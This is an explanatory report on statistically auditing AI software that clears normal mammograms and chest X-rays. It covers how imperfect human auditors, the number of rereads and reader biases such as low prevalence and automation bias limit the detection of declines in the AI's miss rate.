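The miss rate varies fifteenfold while the films, the software and the panel stay the same. Even among the four urgent misses, the panel was unanimous about only one, a mass beside the heart that CT confirmed, and split two to one on the other three. One of those three was a small nodule that earlier and later CT scans showed to be a stable lymph node. The panel had no access to those scans, so it counted the nodule as an urgent miss by majority vote, although the AI had arguably made no mistake.

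Other studies measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis*, two radiologists in India read 60 chest films. Their kappa was 0.83 on whether a film suggested tuberculosis and 0.45 on whether it was abnormal, though with so few films the true value of the second figure could lie between 0.12 and 0.78. Pairs of readers in the Kenyan survey in *‘If not TB, what could it be?’* had a kappa of 0.41. Radiologists and clinicians in *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting* agreed on whether a film was normal or abnormal 87.9% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.59 because much of that agreement would be expected by chance. When the radiologists in *Doctor’s Orders* first read 477 patients' films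 separately, their results matched for 274 patients, or 57%.

The Indian result suggests that auditors would agree more often if a hospital asked them a narrow question. "Did the AI miss anything that should have changed this patient's care?" is probably better than "Is this film normal?", although answering it still requires judgement.

Radiologists do not always agree with themselves either. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists read 65 chest CTs twice, and each changed the verdict on between 11 and 21 scans. The Kenyan readers, by contrast, were perfectly consistent. *Accuracy of the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, a study of children treated for pneumonia, comes closest to an audit of cleared exams. A second reader reviewed 46 films that had first been reported as normal and found changes in six, or 13%. The researchers took the second reading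 as correct, but they had no further test to show which reader was right.

### What an auditor's mistakes do to the count

In breast screening the miss rate is far lower than on hospital chest films, and a fallible auditor causes more trouble. Call the radiologist who rereads cleared exams the auditor. Let p be the true miss rate among those exams, and let Se and Sp be the auditor's own sensitivity and specificity. The auditor flags exams from two groups. A share p of the cleared exams show disease, and the auditor flags a fraction Se of them. The remaining share, 1 − p, are healthy, and the auditor wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two gives

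flagged share = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

which is the standard formula for any imperfect test, as in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*.

Suppose that p is 0.55 per 1,000, a figure the next section explains, and that the auditor has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.96. Those are respectable values for a human reader. *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study* reports that a panel looking for pneumonia had a sensitivity of 77.3% and a specificity of 96.3% against an expert. If the auditor rereads 100,000 cleared exams, 55 of them show disease, and the auditor flags 41 of those. The auditor also flags 3,998 of the 99,945 healthy exams. In total, the auditor flags about 40 exams per 1,000, and only about one flag in 100 is a real miss.

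False alarms are a bigger problem because their number depends on the auditor. If it stayed constant, a hospital could watch for a rise above the usual 40 per 1,000, but a very small change in the auditor can hide a large change in the AI.

| Flags per 100,000 cleared exams | Real misses | Healthy exams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 41 | 3,998 | 4,039 |
| The AI's miss rate doubles | 82 | 3,996 | 4,078 |
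| The auditor's specificity falls from 0.960 to 0.959 | 41 | 4,098 | 4,139 |

Doubling the AI's misses adds 39 flags. A fall of 0.001 in the auditor's specificity adds 100, or 1 per 1,000, which is more than p itself. A hospital that looked only at the total number of flags would mistake the fall in specificity for a serious decline in the AI, and might not notice a doubling of the AI's misses.

Real readers vary by much more than 0.001. Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's AI silently at two London services for two consecutive periods, totalling about two months. The first reader's recall rate (the share of women called back for tests) rose from 3.8% to 4.7% at one service and fell from 5.3% to 4.7% at the other. These shifts are 16 and 11 times the size of p. Each period covered only a few thousand women, so chance could explain both shifts, and the number of cancers also differed between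 the periods. Over a longer span, the researchers did find that human readers had become more specific, comparing 2023 with 2016. An auditor who changed in that way would flag fewer cleared exams and make the AI look better.

### Correcting for the auditor

If the hospital knows Se and Sp, it can solve the formula for p:

p = (flagged share + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it and describes its weak points. In the example, the numerator is 0.04039 − 0.04 = 0.00039 and the denominator is 0.71. Dividing gives the true value, 0.55 per 1,000.

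The correction cannot work if Se equals 1 − Sp, because the denominator is then zero. Such an auditor flags diseased and healthy exams equally often, so the flags contain no information about disease. Few radiologists are that inaccurate, and a wrong value for Sp is a more likely problem. If the hospital assumes 0.960 when the auditor's specificity has fallen to 0.959, the corrected miss rate is 1.96 per 1,000, more than three times the true rate. If specificity has instead risen to 0.961, the corrected rate is −0.86 per 1,000, which is impossible.

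A negative estimate of the miss rate is a sign that one of the inputs is wrong. Some analysts replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody surveys. Doing this in an audit of cleared exams would be a mistake, because a hospital would read a miss rate of zero as proof that the AI is perfect.

Even if the hospital knew Se and Sp exactly and reread 100,000 exams, chance would leave the corrected miss rate with a standard error of about 0.88 per 1,000, which is larger than the miss rate itself. Uncertainty about specificity would add to this error. To estimate specificity to within 0.001 either way, with 95% confidence, the hospital would have to test the auditor on about 150,000 exams known to be healthy. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive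 on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The error was that large mainly because the test's specificity had been estimated from just 32 uninfected people.

The values of Se and Sp must also hold for the exams under audit. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* requires unbiased accuracy figures "for the given application", and *From case counts to probability sampling* adds that they must stay constant. Cleared exams are unusual on both counts. The diseased ones are those the AI missed, and the Danish study suggests that human readers tend to miss the same ones. If the auditor catches half of them but the hospital assumes three-quarters, the corrected miss rate is 0.36 per 1,000 instead of 0.55. Readers' accuracy may also shift when nearly every exam they read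 is healthy, which a later section covers.

### Building a better reference

The simplest remedy is to have more radiologists read each film. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists read 1,100 chest films for six findings, first alone and then in two panels of three. For every finding, a panel's majority vote was more reproducible than a single radiologist's reading. The panels then discussed their disagreements online, a process called adjudication. Two rounds of discussion resolved most disagreements and further improved reproducibility for some findings.

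The gain could be large for an audit. If three auditors with the accuracy assumed above made mistakes independently, a majority vote would have a sensitivity of 0.84 and would wrongly flag only 4.7 healthy exams per 1,000. About one flag in 11 would be a real miss. Doubling the AI's misses would add 0.46 flags per 1,000 exams, twice the 0.23 added if every auditor's specificity fell by 0.001.

But each cleared exam then needs three readings. The readings also aren't fully independent, because the same odd-looking patch of healthy tissue can fool all three readers. Nor does agreement prove that a reading is correct. In the Dutch panel, a majority of the three experienced readers wrongly marked a lymph node as an urgent finding.

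Further tests can settle questions that a panel cannot. If a hospital followed up every flag with a better scan or a biopsy and counted only confirmed disease, the count would exclude false alarms and no longer depend on the auditor's specificity. The rate of confirmed misses would be Se × p, or 41 per 100,000 exams in the example, and it would double if the AI's misses doubled. The hospital would also know that p was at least as high as this rate.

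Testing all 4,039 flagged people to find 41 with disease would be hard to justify, so senior readers would have to filter the flags first. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* illustrates this with AI as the auditor. The AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for further human review. The readers dismissed most of them, often after comparing them with the woman's earlier mammograms, and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Recalling 55 women is manageable, but any cancer among the other 1,290 would have gone uncounted, as would the 14 misses per 100,000 that the auditor in the example never flags. If the auditor's sensitivity changed, the number of confirmed misses would change too, and the hospital could again blame or credit the AI for it.

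Statisticians have a third remedy that needs no reference standard, the latent class model. It treats the true state of each patient as hidden and infers it from the pattern of several tests. Suppose three auditors read every cleared exam. The share of exams that all three flag should be

p × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃)

and there is a similar expression for each of the other seven combinations of verdicts. The eight shares must add up to 1, so they supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: p, three sensitivities and three specificities. A computer can therefore estimate them all. With two auditors there would be three numbers and five unknowns, which is not enough. The AI cannot serve as one of the three tests, because it gave every cleared exam the same answer.

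Multiplying the terms is valid only if the auditors' errors are independent once we know whether the patient has the disease. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why this fails: the tests work in a similar way, or all of them do worse on mild disease. Both apply to radiologists who look at the same image. A faint tumour is hard for every auditor to see, and if all three miss it, the model will probably not count it as disease. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which applied the method to a genetic test, notes that positively correlated errors make every test look more accurate than it is. It found no convincing sign of such errors among its laboratory methods, and mentions research in which the assumption was reasonable or did little harm. Laboratories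 can run chemically different tests on one sample, and the equivalent for cleared exams would be to combine a reading with a source that does not depend on the image.

### Can a weaker reader audit a stronger one?

It may seem absurd to have a radiologist judge an AI that finds more cancers than the radiologist does. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) object more generally that treating human labels as the truth assumes humans are better than the machine. An AI that became better than the people checking it could even appear to get worse, because it would disagree with them more often.

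Xu and colleagues proposed a partial solution to this that uses only rates of agreement. If readers who are right tend to be right about the same items, two equally accurate readers must agree at least as often as the square of their accuracy. Two who agree on 88% of films can therefore each be right on at most 94%, the square root of 0.88, which gives an upper limit on human accuracy. The machine's rate of agreement with the humans' combined label gives a lower limit on its own accuracy, provided that when the combined label is wrong, the machine is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. If the machine's lower limit is above the humans' upper limit, the machine is more accurate than the average human. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a language model's lower limit was 91.9% and the human upper limit was 90.4%.

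The method does not transfer well to cleared exams. It measures overall accuracy, which is a poor guide to missed disease when disease is rare. In Google's study, a machine that cleared every mammogram would have been right for 98.3% of the women, compared with about 94% for the first reader, but it would have found no cancers. The proviso about repeated mistakes may also not hold for lesions that are hard for both people and software. Xu and colleagues advise researchers to check the assumptions against a small set of true answers where possible. A hospital would get those answers from scans, biopsies or follow-up.

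A better reply to the objection is that an auditor does not have to be a better reader than the AI overall. The auditor only has to notice some of the AI's mistakes, which a further test can then confirm. Kelly and colleagues simulated a pathway in which the AI replaced one of the two human readers. It found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but the two humans found 40 that it had missed, including 35 of a high-risk type. In a similar case from the Danish follow-up study, at a cut-off giving 98% sensitivity, the AI passed a film on which a tumour looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had reported it and sent the patient for CT.

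How well this works for drift depends on which new mistakes the AI makes. If it begins to miss more exams, the flagged share changes by

(Se − (1 − Sp)) × change in p

where Se is now the auditor's sensitivity for the new misses in particular. A faulty scanner setting might make the AI clear films with large, obvious tumours. A radiologist would flag nearly all of those, so a reader who is worse than the AI in normal times could still expose the fault. But the AI might instead begin to pass more of the faint lesions that radiologists also pass. If the auditor flagged those no more often than healthy exams, about 4% of the time, the flagged share would not move at all, however many exams the hospital reread.

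## How many cleared exams must be reread to notice a decline?

Nash and colleagues proposed that radiologists reread a random selection of the films that AI clears, but they did not say how many. That number depends mainly on how often the AI misses disease, because radiologists can detect a decline only by finding more misses than usual. If misses are rare, they must reread a great many exams to find even a few. For breast screening, a Spanish trial called AITIC gives a usable estimate of the miss rate.

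### The AITIC trial

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran AITIC in the screening programme of Córdoba and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who came for routine two-yearly screening between March 2022 and January 2024. It excluded women with breast implants or symptoms, according to CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*.

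Each woman's exam went through two strategies in parallel. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every exam without AI. In the AI strategy, software called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts.

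| | Double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings in total | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy therefore cut the radiologists' readings by 63.6%. The researchers had decided in advance to call it "noninferior" on detection and recall if it was at most 5% worse than double reading, in relative terms. It met that standard on detection, which was 15.2% higher, but not on recall. According to the abstract in cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the recall rate was 14.8% higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.0% to 20.6%, so even the low end of the range was outside the margin. Allegretto wrongly reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers,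 reduces workload* that recall had achieved noninferiority.

Together, the AI strategy and double reading found 252 cancers. Both found 174, the AI strategy alone found 54, and double reading alone found 24. Of those 24, 11 were in exams the AI had cleared, and 13 were in exams it had passed to radiologists, who did not recall the woman. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. But the 54 include every cancer that only the AI strategy found, so the comparable figure is the 24 that only double reading found. All 54 were in exams that radiologists read with AI support. Clearing exams saved work but could only miss cancers, not find more. ScreenPoint Medical also states that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use.

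The important figure for an auditor is 11 missed cancers among 19,917 cleared exams, or 0.55 per 1,000. This rate is probably too low because it leaves out any cancer that both human readers also missed. Some of those would have appeared later as interval cancers, which the trial could not assess. If one strategy found a cancer that the other had missed, the woman went for tests straight away, so nobody could see what would have happened to her under the other strategy alone.

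The figure is also imprecise because it rests on only 11 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.99 per 1,000. It also averages two quite different rates. Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis exams, which combine X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional picture. The AI cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis exams and about 10,760 ordinary mammograms, so it missed roughly 0.98 cancers per 1,000 in the first group and 0.19 in the second.

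### A programme of 100,000 women

Suppose that a programme screens 100,000 women a year and that the AI clears 63.6% of them, as in Córdoba. Of the 63,600 cleared exams, about 35 would show a cancer that double reading would have found. The programme has two radiologists reread a random 5% of cleared exams:

63,600 × 0.05 = 3,180 exams

3,180 × 11 ÷ 19,917 = 1.76 cancers

If the AI's miss rate doubled, the audit would find 3.51 cancers on average. The actual number in any year would vary by chance. For rare, independent events with an average of λ, the probability of finding exactly k follows the Poisson distribution:

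P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

This gives the following chances for one year's audit.

| Cancers found | Usual miss rate (λ = 1.76) | Doubled miss rate (λ = 3.51) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 3% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 18% |
| 3 | 16% | 22% |
| 4 | 7% | 19% |
| 5 or more | 3% | 28% |

If the programme raises the alarm at five cancers, it will have a false alarm about one year in 30, but only a 28% chance of noticing within a year that the miss rate has doubled. Raising the alarm at four would increase that chance to 47%, but would cause a false alarm one year in ten. In a year at the doubled rate, the AI would miss about 35 more cancers than usual, and the audit would probably not raise an alarm.

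Rereading more exams makes it easier to tell the usual rate from a doubled one. With 20,000 rereads, the audit would find 11 cancers on average at the usual rate and 22 at the doubled rate. An alarm set at 18 cancers would go off falsely in 3% of years and detect the doubling 84% of the time. Statisticians often aim to detect a change 80% of the time, called 80% power. About 16,400 rereads would achieve that if the programme accepted false alarms in up to 5% of years. The programme would therefore need to reread somewhere near 20,000 exams, almost a third of all those cleared.

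Such an audit would add many readings, but the AI strategy would still need fewer than double reading. Double reading of 100,000 exams takes 200,000 readings, while the AI strategy takes about 72,800, or 63.6% fewer. Having two radiologists reread 20,000 cleared exams adds 40,000 readings, which reduces the saving to 43.6%.

Using one radiologist for each reread wouldn't help much. According to ScreenPoint Medical, only one of the two readers had seen the cancer in 10 of the 11 missed cases (91%), so a single reader would have found about 6 of the 11 on average. To find as many cancers as with two readers, the audit would have to cover about 36,500 exams.

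An audit's power to detect a decline depends on the number of exams radiologists reread, not on the percentage. A programme that screened 630,000 women could reach 20,000 rereads with a 5% audit. Smaller programmes that use the same software could pool their results, but this makes a fault at one hospital harder to see.

### Monitoring as a statistical test

Few of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed used statistical methods of monitoring. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring should be a formal test with stated error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

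The test for drift in the first section can be restated as a choice between two hypotheses. Under H₀, performance has not fallen by more than the hospital will tolerate, and under H₁, it has. The hospital assumes H₀ until the data make it implausible. A type I error is a false alarm, and a type II error is a decline that the test misses. The 5% audit has a type I error rate of 3% and, if the miss rate doubles, a type II error rate of 72%. If a programme had to publish the type II rate, it would be hard to describe the audit as a safeguard against a doubling.

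The calculation assumed that the programme knew the AI's usual miss rate exactly, but AITIC's confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 0.99 per 1,000. If the true rate were 0.99, the alarm at five cancers would sound in 21% of years when nothing was wrong. If it were 0.28, the alarm would have a 3% chance of sounding even if the miss rate doubled. Dolin and colleagues offer a second version of the test that compares current performance with a fixed minimum and so needs no baseline. The programme would then have to decide what miss rate it could accept, and the number of rereads would still limit how well it could tell whether the AI met that standard.

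A more serious weakness is that a small audit is likely to pass the AI even if its performance has declined. The null hypothesis, H₀, assumes that performance has held up, and an audit too small to detect a decline will not reject it. Dolin and colleagues say that the comparison with earlier performance is particularly useful for demonstrating that performance has held up, but failing to reject H₀ does not demonstrate this. A noninferiority trial such as AITIC starts from the opposite assumption, that the new method is worse by more than an accepted margin, and requires evidence against it. An audit could do the same by assuming that the miss rate has doubled and requiring the programme to find few enough missed cancers to rule this out.

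With 3,180 rereads, the programme could rule out a doubling (at the usual 5% level) only if it found no cancers, which would happen in just 17% of years when the AI was performing normally. With 20,000 rereads, it could rule out a doubling if it found 14 cancers or fewer, which would happen in 85% of normal years. So an audit of about 20,000 exams could detect a doubling or give good evidence against one, while the 5% audit would usually do neither.

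### Choosing which exams to reread

Radiologists can find more misses for the same effort if they reread the cleared exams to which the AI gave the highest scores. As an invented example, suppose that exams with a score of 7 make up one-seventh of the cleared exams but contain half of the missed cancers. The miss rate in this group is then 3.5 times the average, or 1.9 per 1,000. If all 3,180 rereads came from this group, radiologists would find 6.1 cancers in a normal year and 12.3 if the miss rate doubled at every score. With an alarm at 11 cancers, false alarms would occur in 5% of years, and the chance of noticing the doubling would rise from 28% to 68%.

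Dolin and colleagues recommend a similar approach, active learning, in which software chooses the exams whose true answers would be most informative. One way is to pick exams on which several models disagree, as the five haemorrhage models at Stanford did. They report that some ways of choosing exams make a test more powerful without invalidating its error rates.

The AI may give a very low score to an exam that shows cancer. For example, a scanner update might make some tumours look like ordinary tissue, so that the AI gives those exams scores of 1 or 2. The number of missed cancers could then double while the audit of exams with a score of 7 still found about six a year, because auditors would never open the exams with the new mistakes.

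A mixed sample reduces this danger. The programme might reread 2,180 exams with a score of 7 and 1,000 exams chosen at random from the other 54,500. It could not simply add up the cancers from both groups, because an exam in the second group had a much smaller chance of selection. Instead, it would estimate the misses in each group separately and add the estimates:

misses in a group = cancers found × exams in the group ÷ exams reread

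Each cancer found at score 7 would represent about 4 missed cancers, and each one found elsewhere would represent about 55. In nearly three out of four normal years, reviewers would find no cancers in the second group. A single cancer there would raise the estimated total by about 55, although the AI normally misses only 35. The random part of the sample is therefore a poor way to measure the overall miss rate, but it gives the programme some chance of finding mistakes at low scores.

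### Chest X-rays

AI misses abnormalities on chest films more often than it misses cancers on mammograms, so an auditor learns more from each reread. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of AI that sorts normal films from abnormal ones. Dividing each study's misses by the number of films the AI classified as normal gives rates from 0.8 per 1,000 at visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates to 270 per 1,000 in a British hospital study. Much of this range comes from differences between patients, because hospitals see far more disease than screening centres. Definitions also affect the rates, as the Dutch study in the previous section showed.

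In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI for a year at five NHS hospital sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The AI called 12,422 of 63,083 films normal. Experts who reviewed its disagreements with radiologists' reports found 31 clinically significant misses. The trial's abstract gives a miss rate of 0.05%, which is 31 divided by all 63,083 films. An audit of cleared exams should instead divide by the 12,422 films the AI called normal, which gives 0.25%, five times as high.

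As a rule of thumb from the mammography example, radiologists must reread enough exams to find about 11 misses in a normal year to have a good chance of noticing a doubling of the miss rate. The number of exams to reread is therefore about 11 divided by the normal miss rate.

| Cleared exams | Misses per 1,000 | Rereads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, AITIC | 0.55 | 20,000 |
| Preventive chest films, Moscow | 0.92 | 12,000 |
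| Chest films at five NHS sites, clinically significant misses | 2.5 | 4,400 |
| Chest films at Korean health checks | 7.1 | 1,500 |
| Chest films at four Danish hospitals, any abnormality | 77 | 140 |

The Danish figure is so low partly because it includes trivial misses. An audit that counted only critical ones would need about 1,400 rereads.

Chest films require fewer rereads than mammograms, but the AI also clears fewer of them, so rereading a small percentage can still be inadequate. A 5% audit at the five NHS sites would cover about 620 cleared films a year and find one or two significant misses, which is no better than the 5% audit of mammograms. Reaching 4,400 rereads would mean rereading 35% of the cleared films.

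### Sudden failures and slow declines

The 5% mammography audit does much better when the AI fails badly.

| Miss rate compared with usual | Chance of an alarm within a year |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 28% |
| 3 times | 61% |
| 5 times | 94% |
| 10 times | over 99.9% |

If the software failed completely and cleared exams at random, the miss rate would rise to the prevalence of cancer, which was at least 8 per 1,000 women in AITIC. Radiologists rereading 265 cleared exams a month would then find about two cancers a month and trigger the alarm in two to three months on average. A random audit of this size is therefore worth running to guard against a disastrous update or a badly configured scanner.

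Rereading cleared exams is much less reliable at detecting a slow decline. If the miss rate rose by 15% a year, it would double in five years. The chance of an alarm would be 5% in the first year and 28% in the fifth, and the chance of no alarm in all five years would be 43%. By then the AI would have missed about 97 more cancers than at its original rate. Dolin and colleagues list detecting gradual declines as an unsolved problem in monitoring, particularly when the decline affects only some patients.

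A running total helps because an annual count discards the evidence from earlier years. Suppose the miss rate doubles and stays there. Over three years the audit would cover 9,540 exams, and an alarm set at ten cancers would have a 61% chance of sounding, compared with 4% if nothing had changed. But the AI would have missed about 105 extra cancers in those three years.

Declines in a subgroup are even harder to detect. If a hospital that accounts for a tenth of the programme installs a new scanner, the AI's miss rate there might rise fivefold, which is about the size of the gap between tomosynthesis and ordinary mammography in AITIC. The whole audit would then find an average of only 2.5 cancers, up from 1.8, and the chance of an alarm would be 10%. The audit would include 318 exams from that hospital, and there is a 42% chance that none of them would show a cancer, even though the AI would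 be missing 14 more cancers a year there.

The programme could set a separate alarm for each hospital, scanner type and age group, but this would raise the overall chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent subgroups and a 3% yearly chance of a false alarm in each, at least one would sound in about half of all years. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control false alarms across many simultaneous tests. These methods require stronger evidence before any one alarm sounds, so each subgroup would need more rereads than if the programme monitored it alone.

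## Do readers stay accurate when the mix of exams changes?

The audit sizes in the previous section are based on the assumption that radiologists find the same share of cancers however rare the cancers are. Experiments on screening mammograms give reason to doubt this. Nash and colleagues raise a separate concern about clinical work, that radiologists may lose their sense of what normal looks like once software removes the normal exams. An auditor of cleared exams sees mostly normal ones, while a radiologist reading the remaining caseload sees a smaller share of normal exams than before, so their accuracy should shift in opposite directions.

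### One programme, two lists

In the AITIC trial in Córdoba, 241 of the exams that the AI sent to radiologists showed cancer, or 21 per 1,000, compared with 0.55 per 1,000 among the exams it cleared. A radiologist reading the exams sent to radiologists would see a cancer about once in 47 exams, while an auditor reading the cleared exams would see one about once in 1,800.

A cautious cut-off still leaves radiologists with many normal exams, unlike the list of only abnormal films that Nash and colleagues write about. In Córdoba, about 98% of the exams that the AI passed to radiologists showed no cancer. At the four Danish hospitals that tested ChestLink, 72% of chest films were abnormal, and removing the cleared films would raise that share only to 78%. Radiologists there would still read 309 of the 429 normal films. The AI would remove the plainly normal films and leave those it could not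 clear with confidence.

### A shifted threshold or a lost ability

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how observers decide under uncertainty, separates two ways in which a reader can change. Suppose that each exam leaves the reader with some degree of suspicion, x. Among healthy exams, x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among diseased exams the curve has the same shape but a higher mean, d′ ("d-prime"). The reader flags every exam on which x exceeds a threshold, t. Then

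sensitivity = Φ(d′ − t)

specificity = Φ(t)

where Φ(y) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below y.

The threshold is how abnormal an exam must look before the reader calls it suspicious, so raising it means more missed disease and fewer false alarms. The distance d′ measures the reader's ability to tell diseased exams from healthy ones. If it shrinks, the reader will have more misses, more false alarms or both. The auditor imagined earlier, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 96%, has a threshold of 1.75 and a d′ of 2.43. Raising the threshold to 2.0 would lower sensitivity to 66% but raise specificity to 98%. If d′ fell to 2.0 and the threshold stayed at 1.75, sensitivity would drop to 60% and specificity would stay at 96%.

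Rare disease gives a reader a good reason to raise the threshold, because more of the suspicious-looking exams will turn out to be healthy. The threshold that minimises the total cost of errors is

t = d′ ÷ 2 + (1 ÷ d′) × ln [k × (1 − p) ÷ p]

where p is the prevalence and k is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Suppose that the auditor's threshold is the best one for the whole Córdoba programme, and that the auditor adjusts it perfectly to each list.

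| Exams in AITIC | Known cancers per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Healthy exams flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exams | 8.1 | 75% | 4.0% |
| Exams the AI passed to radiologists | 21 | 86% | 8.9% |
| Exams the AI cleared | 0.55 | 33% | 0.2% |

An auditor who adjusted this well would find only 18 of the 55 cancers in 100,000 cleared exams, instead of 41, and so would be of little use for finding the AI's misses. The clinical reader's list has the reverse effect, so the reader finds more cancers and recalls more healthy women. In AITIC, the AI strategy recalled more women than double reading did. A lower threshold may be part of the reason, but the radiologists also had the AI's help with those exams, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

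### The same mammograms at 1% and at 50%

Real readers adjust much less than the theory allows. The best evidence comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), an experiment at a Boston hospital that slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Each case had a fictitious name and identity number, and no radiologist reported recognising one. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%.

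| | In the clinic, about 1% cancer | In the laboratory, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy exams flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers the clinic missed, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, in which observers miss more targets when targets are rare.

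In the simple model, the readers' threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, was about 0.44 standard deviations higher in the clinic than in the laboratory. Adjusting perfectly to the drop in prevalence from 50% to 1% would have raised it by about 2.9. Their d′ was 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but with so few cases, chance could explain that gap. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory research by Gur and colleagues in which changing the prevalence shifted readers' confidence ratings but not their overall ability to separate diseased from healthy exams. This also suggests that the threshold moved.

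The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, radiologists had a normal day's work to finish and believed that a real patient was waiting for each result. In the laboratory, the readers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. The researchers could not run a comparison that changed only prevalence, because readers in the clinic would notice at once if half of a day's screening exams showed cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal exams.

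If auditors made about a seventh of the ideal adjustment, as the Boston radiologists did, moving from ordinary screening to cleared exams would lower their sensitivity from 75% to 69% and their false alarms from 4.0% to 2.8%. The change in false alarms matters more to the audit, since even a tiny change in specificity can hide a doubling of the AI's misses. But nobody has tested readers at 0.55 per 1,000, and the effect might level off well before that. Evans and colleagues themselves thought that going from 0.3% to 1% was unlikely to affect readers.

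A Swedish experiment moved in the other direction, towards the list of exams a clinical reader would see. Three breast radiologists reread 758 screening mammograms from a Stockholm hospital, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. The radiologists were not told what proportion came from these women.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% (232 of 379) | 98% (373 of 379) |
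| Reread on the enriched list | 81% (307 of 379) | 67% (255 of 379) |
| Reread again with AI support | 75% (284 of 379) | 86% (326 of 379) |

(The published abstract prints 323 healthy women in the first row, but that would be 85%. The count of 373 in the body of the article fits the percentage.)

The researchers think that the readers gradually realised how common cancer was and subconsciously lowered their threshold. That is probably only part of the explanation. In the simple model, d′ fell from 2.4 in the original screening to 1.3 on the enriched list, so the study readers were also worse at distinguishing women with cancer from those without. The original radiologists were different people, and they could see each woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported. The study readers had neither this information nor earlier mammograms for comparison, which would cause false alarms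 at any prevalence. The enrichment was also extreme, since half of the women had cancer, compared with 2% on the Córdoba radiologists' list.

### When the auditor knows that the AI cleared the exam

An auditor of cleared exams also has reason to relax because the AI has already judged every exam normal. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured it in ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided while cameras tracked their eyes, then interpreted the same 60 six weeks later with software that marks suspicious regions.

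In 14 of the exams, the software had failed to mark a cancer. The readers' median sensitivity on these exams fell from 71% to 39% when they used the software, and their eyes stopped at slightly fewer places per second (0.44 compared with 0.47). In another 14 exams, the software had marked something suspicious in a healthy woman. The readers' median specificity on these rose from 21% to 39%, whereas simply following the software would have led them to raise more false alarms. The readers flagged fewer exams in both groups, so they seem to have used a higher threshold in the second round. The software might have caused this, or seeing the exams again might have. We can't tell which, because the unaided round always came first.

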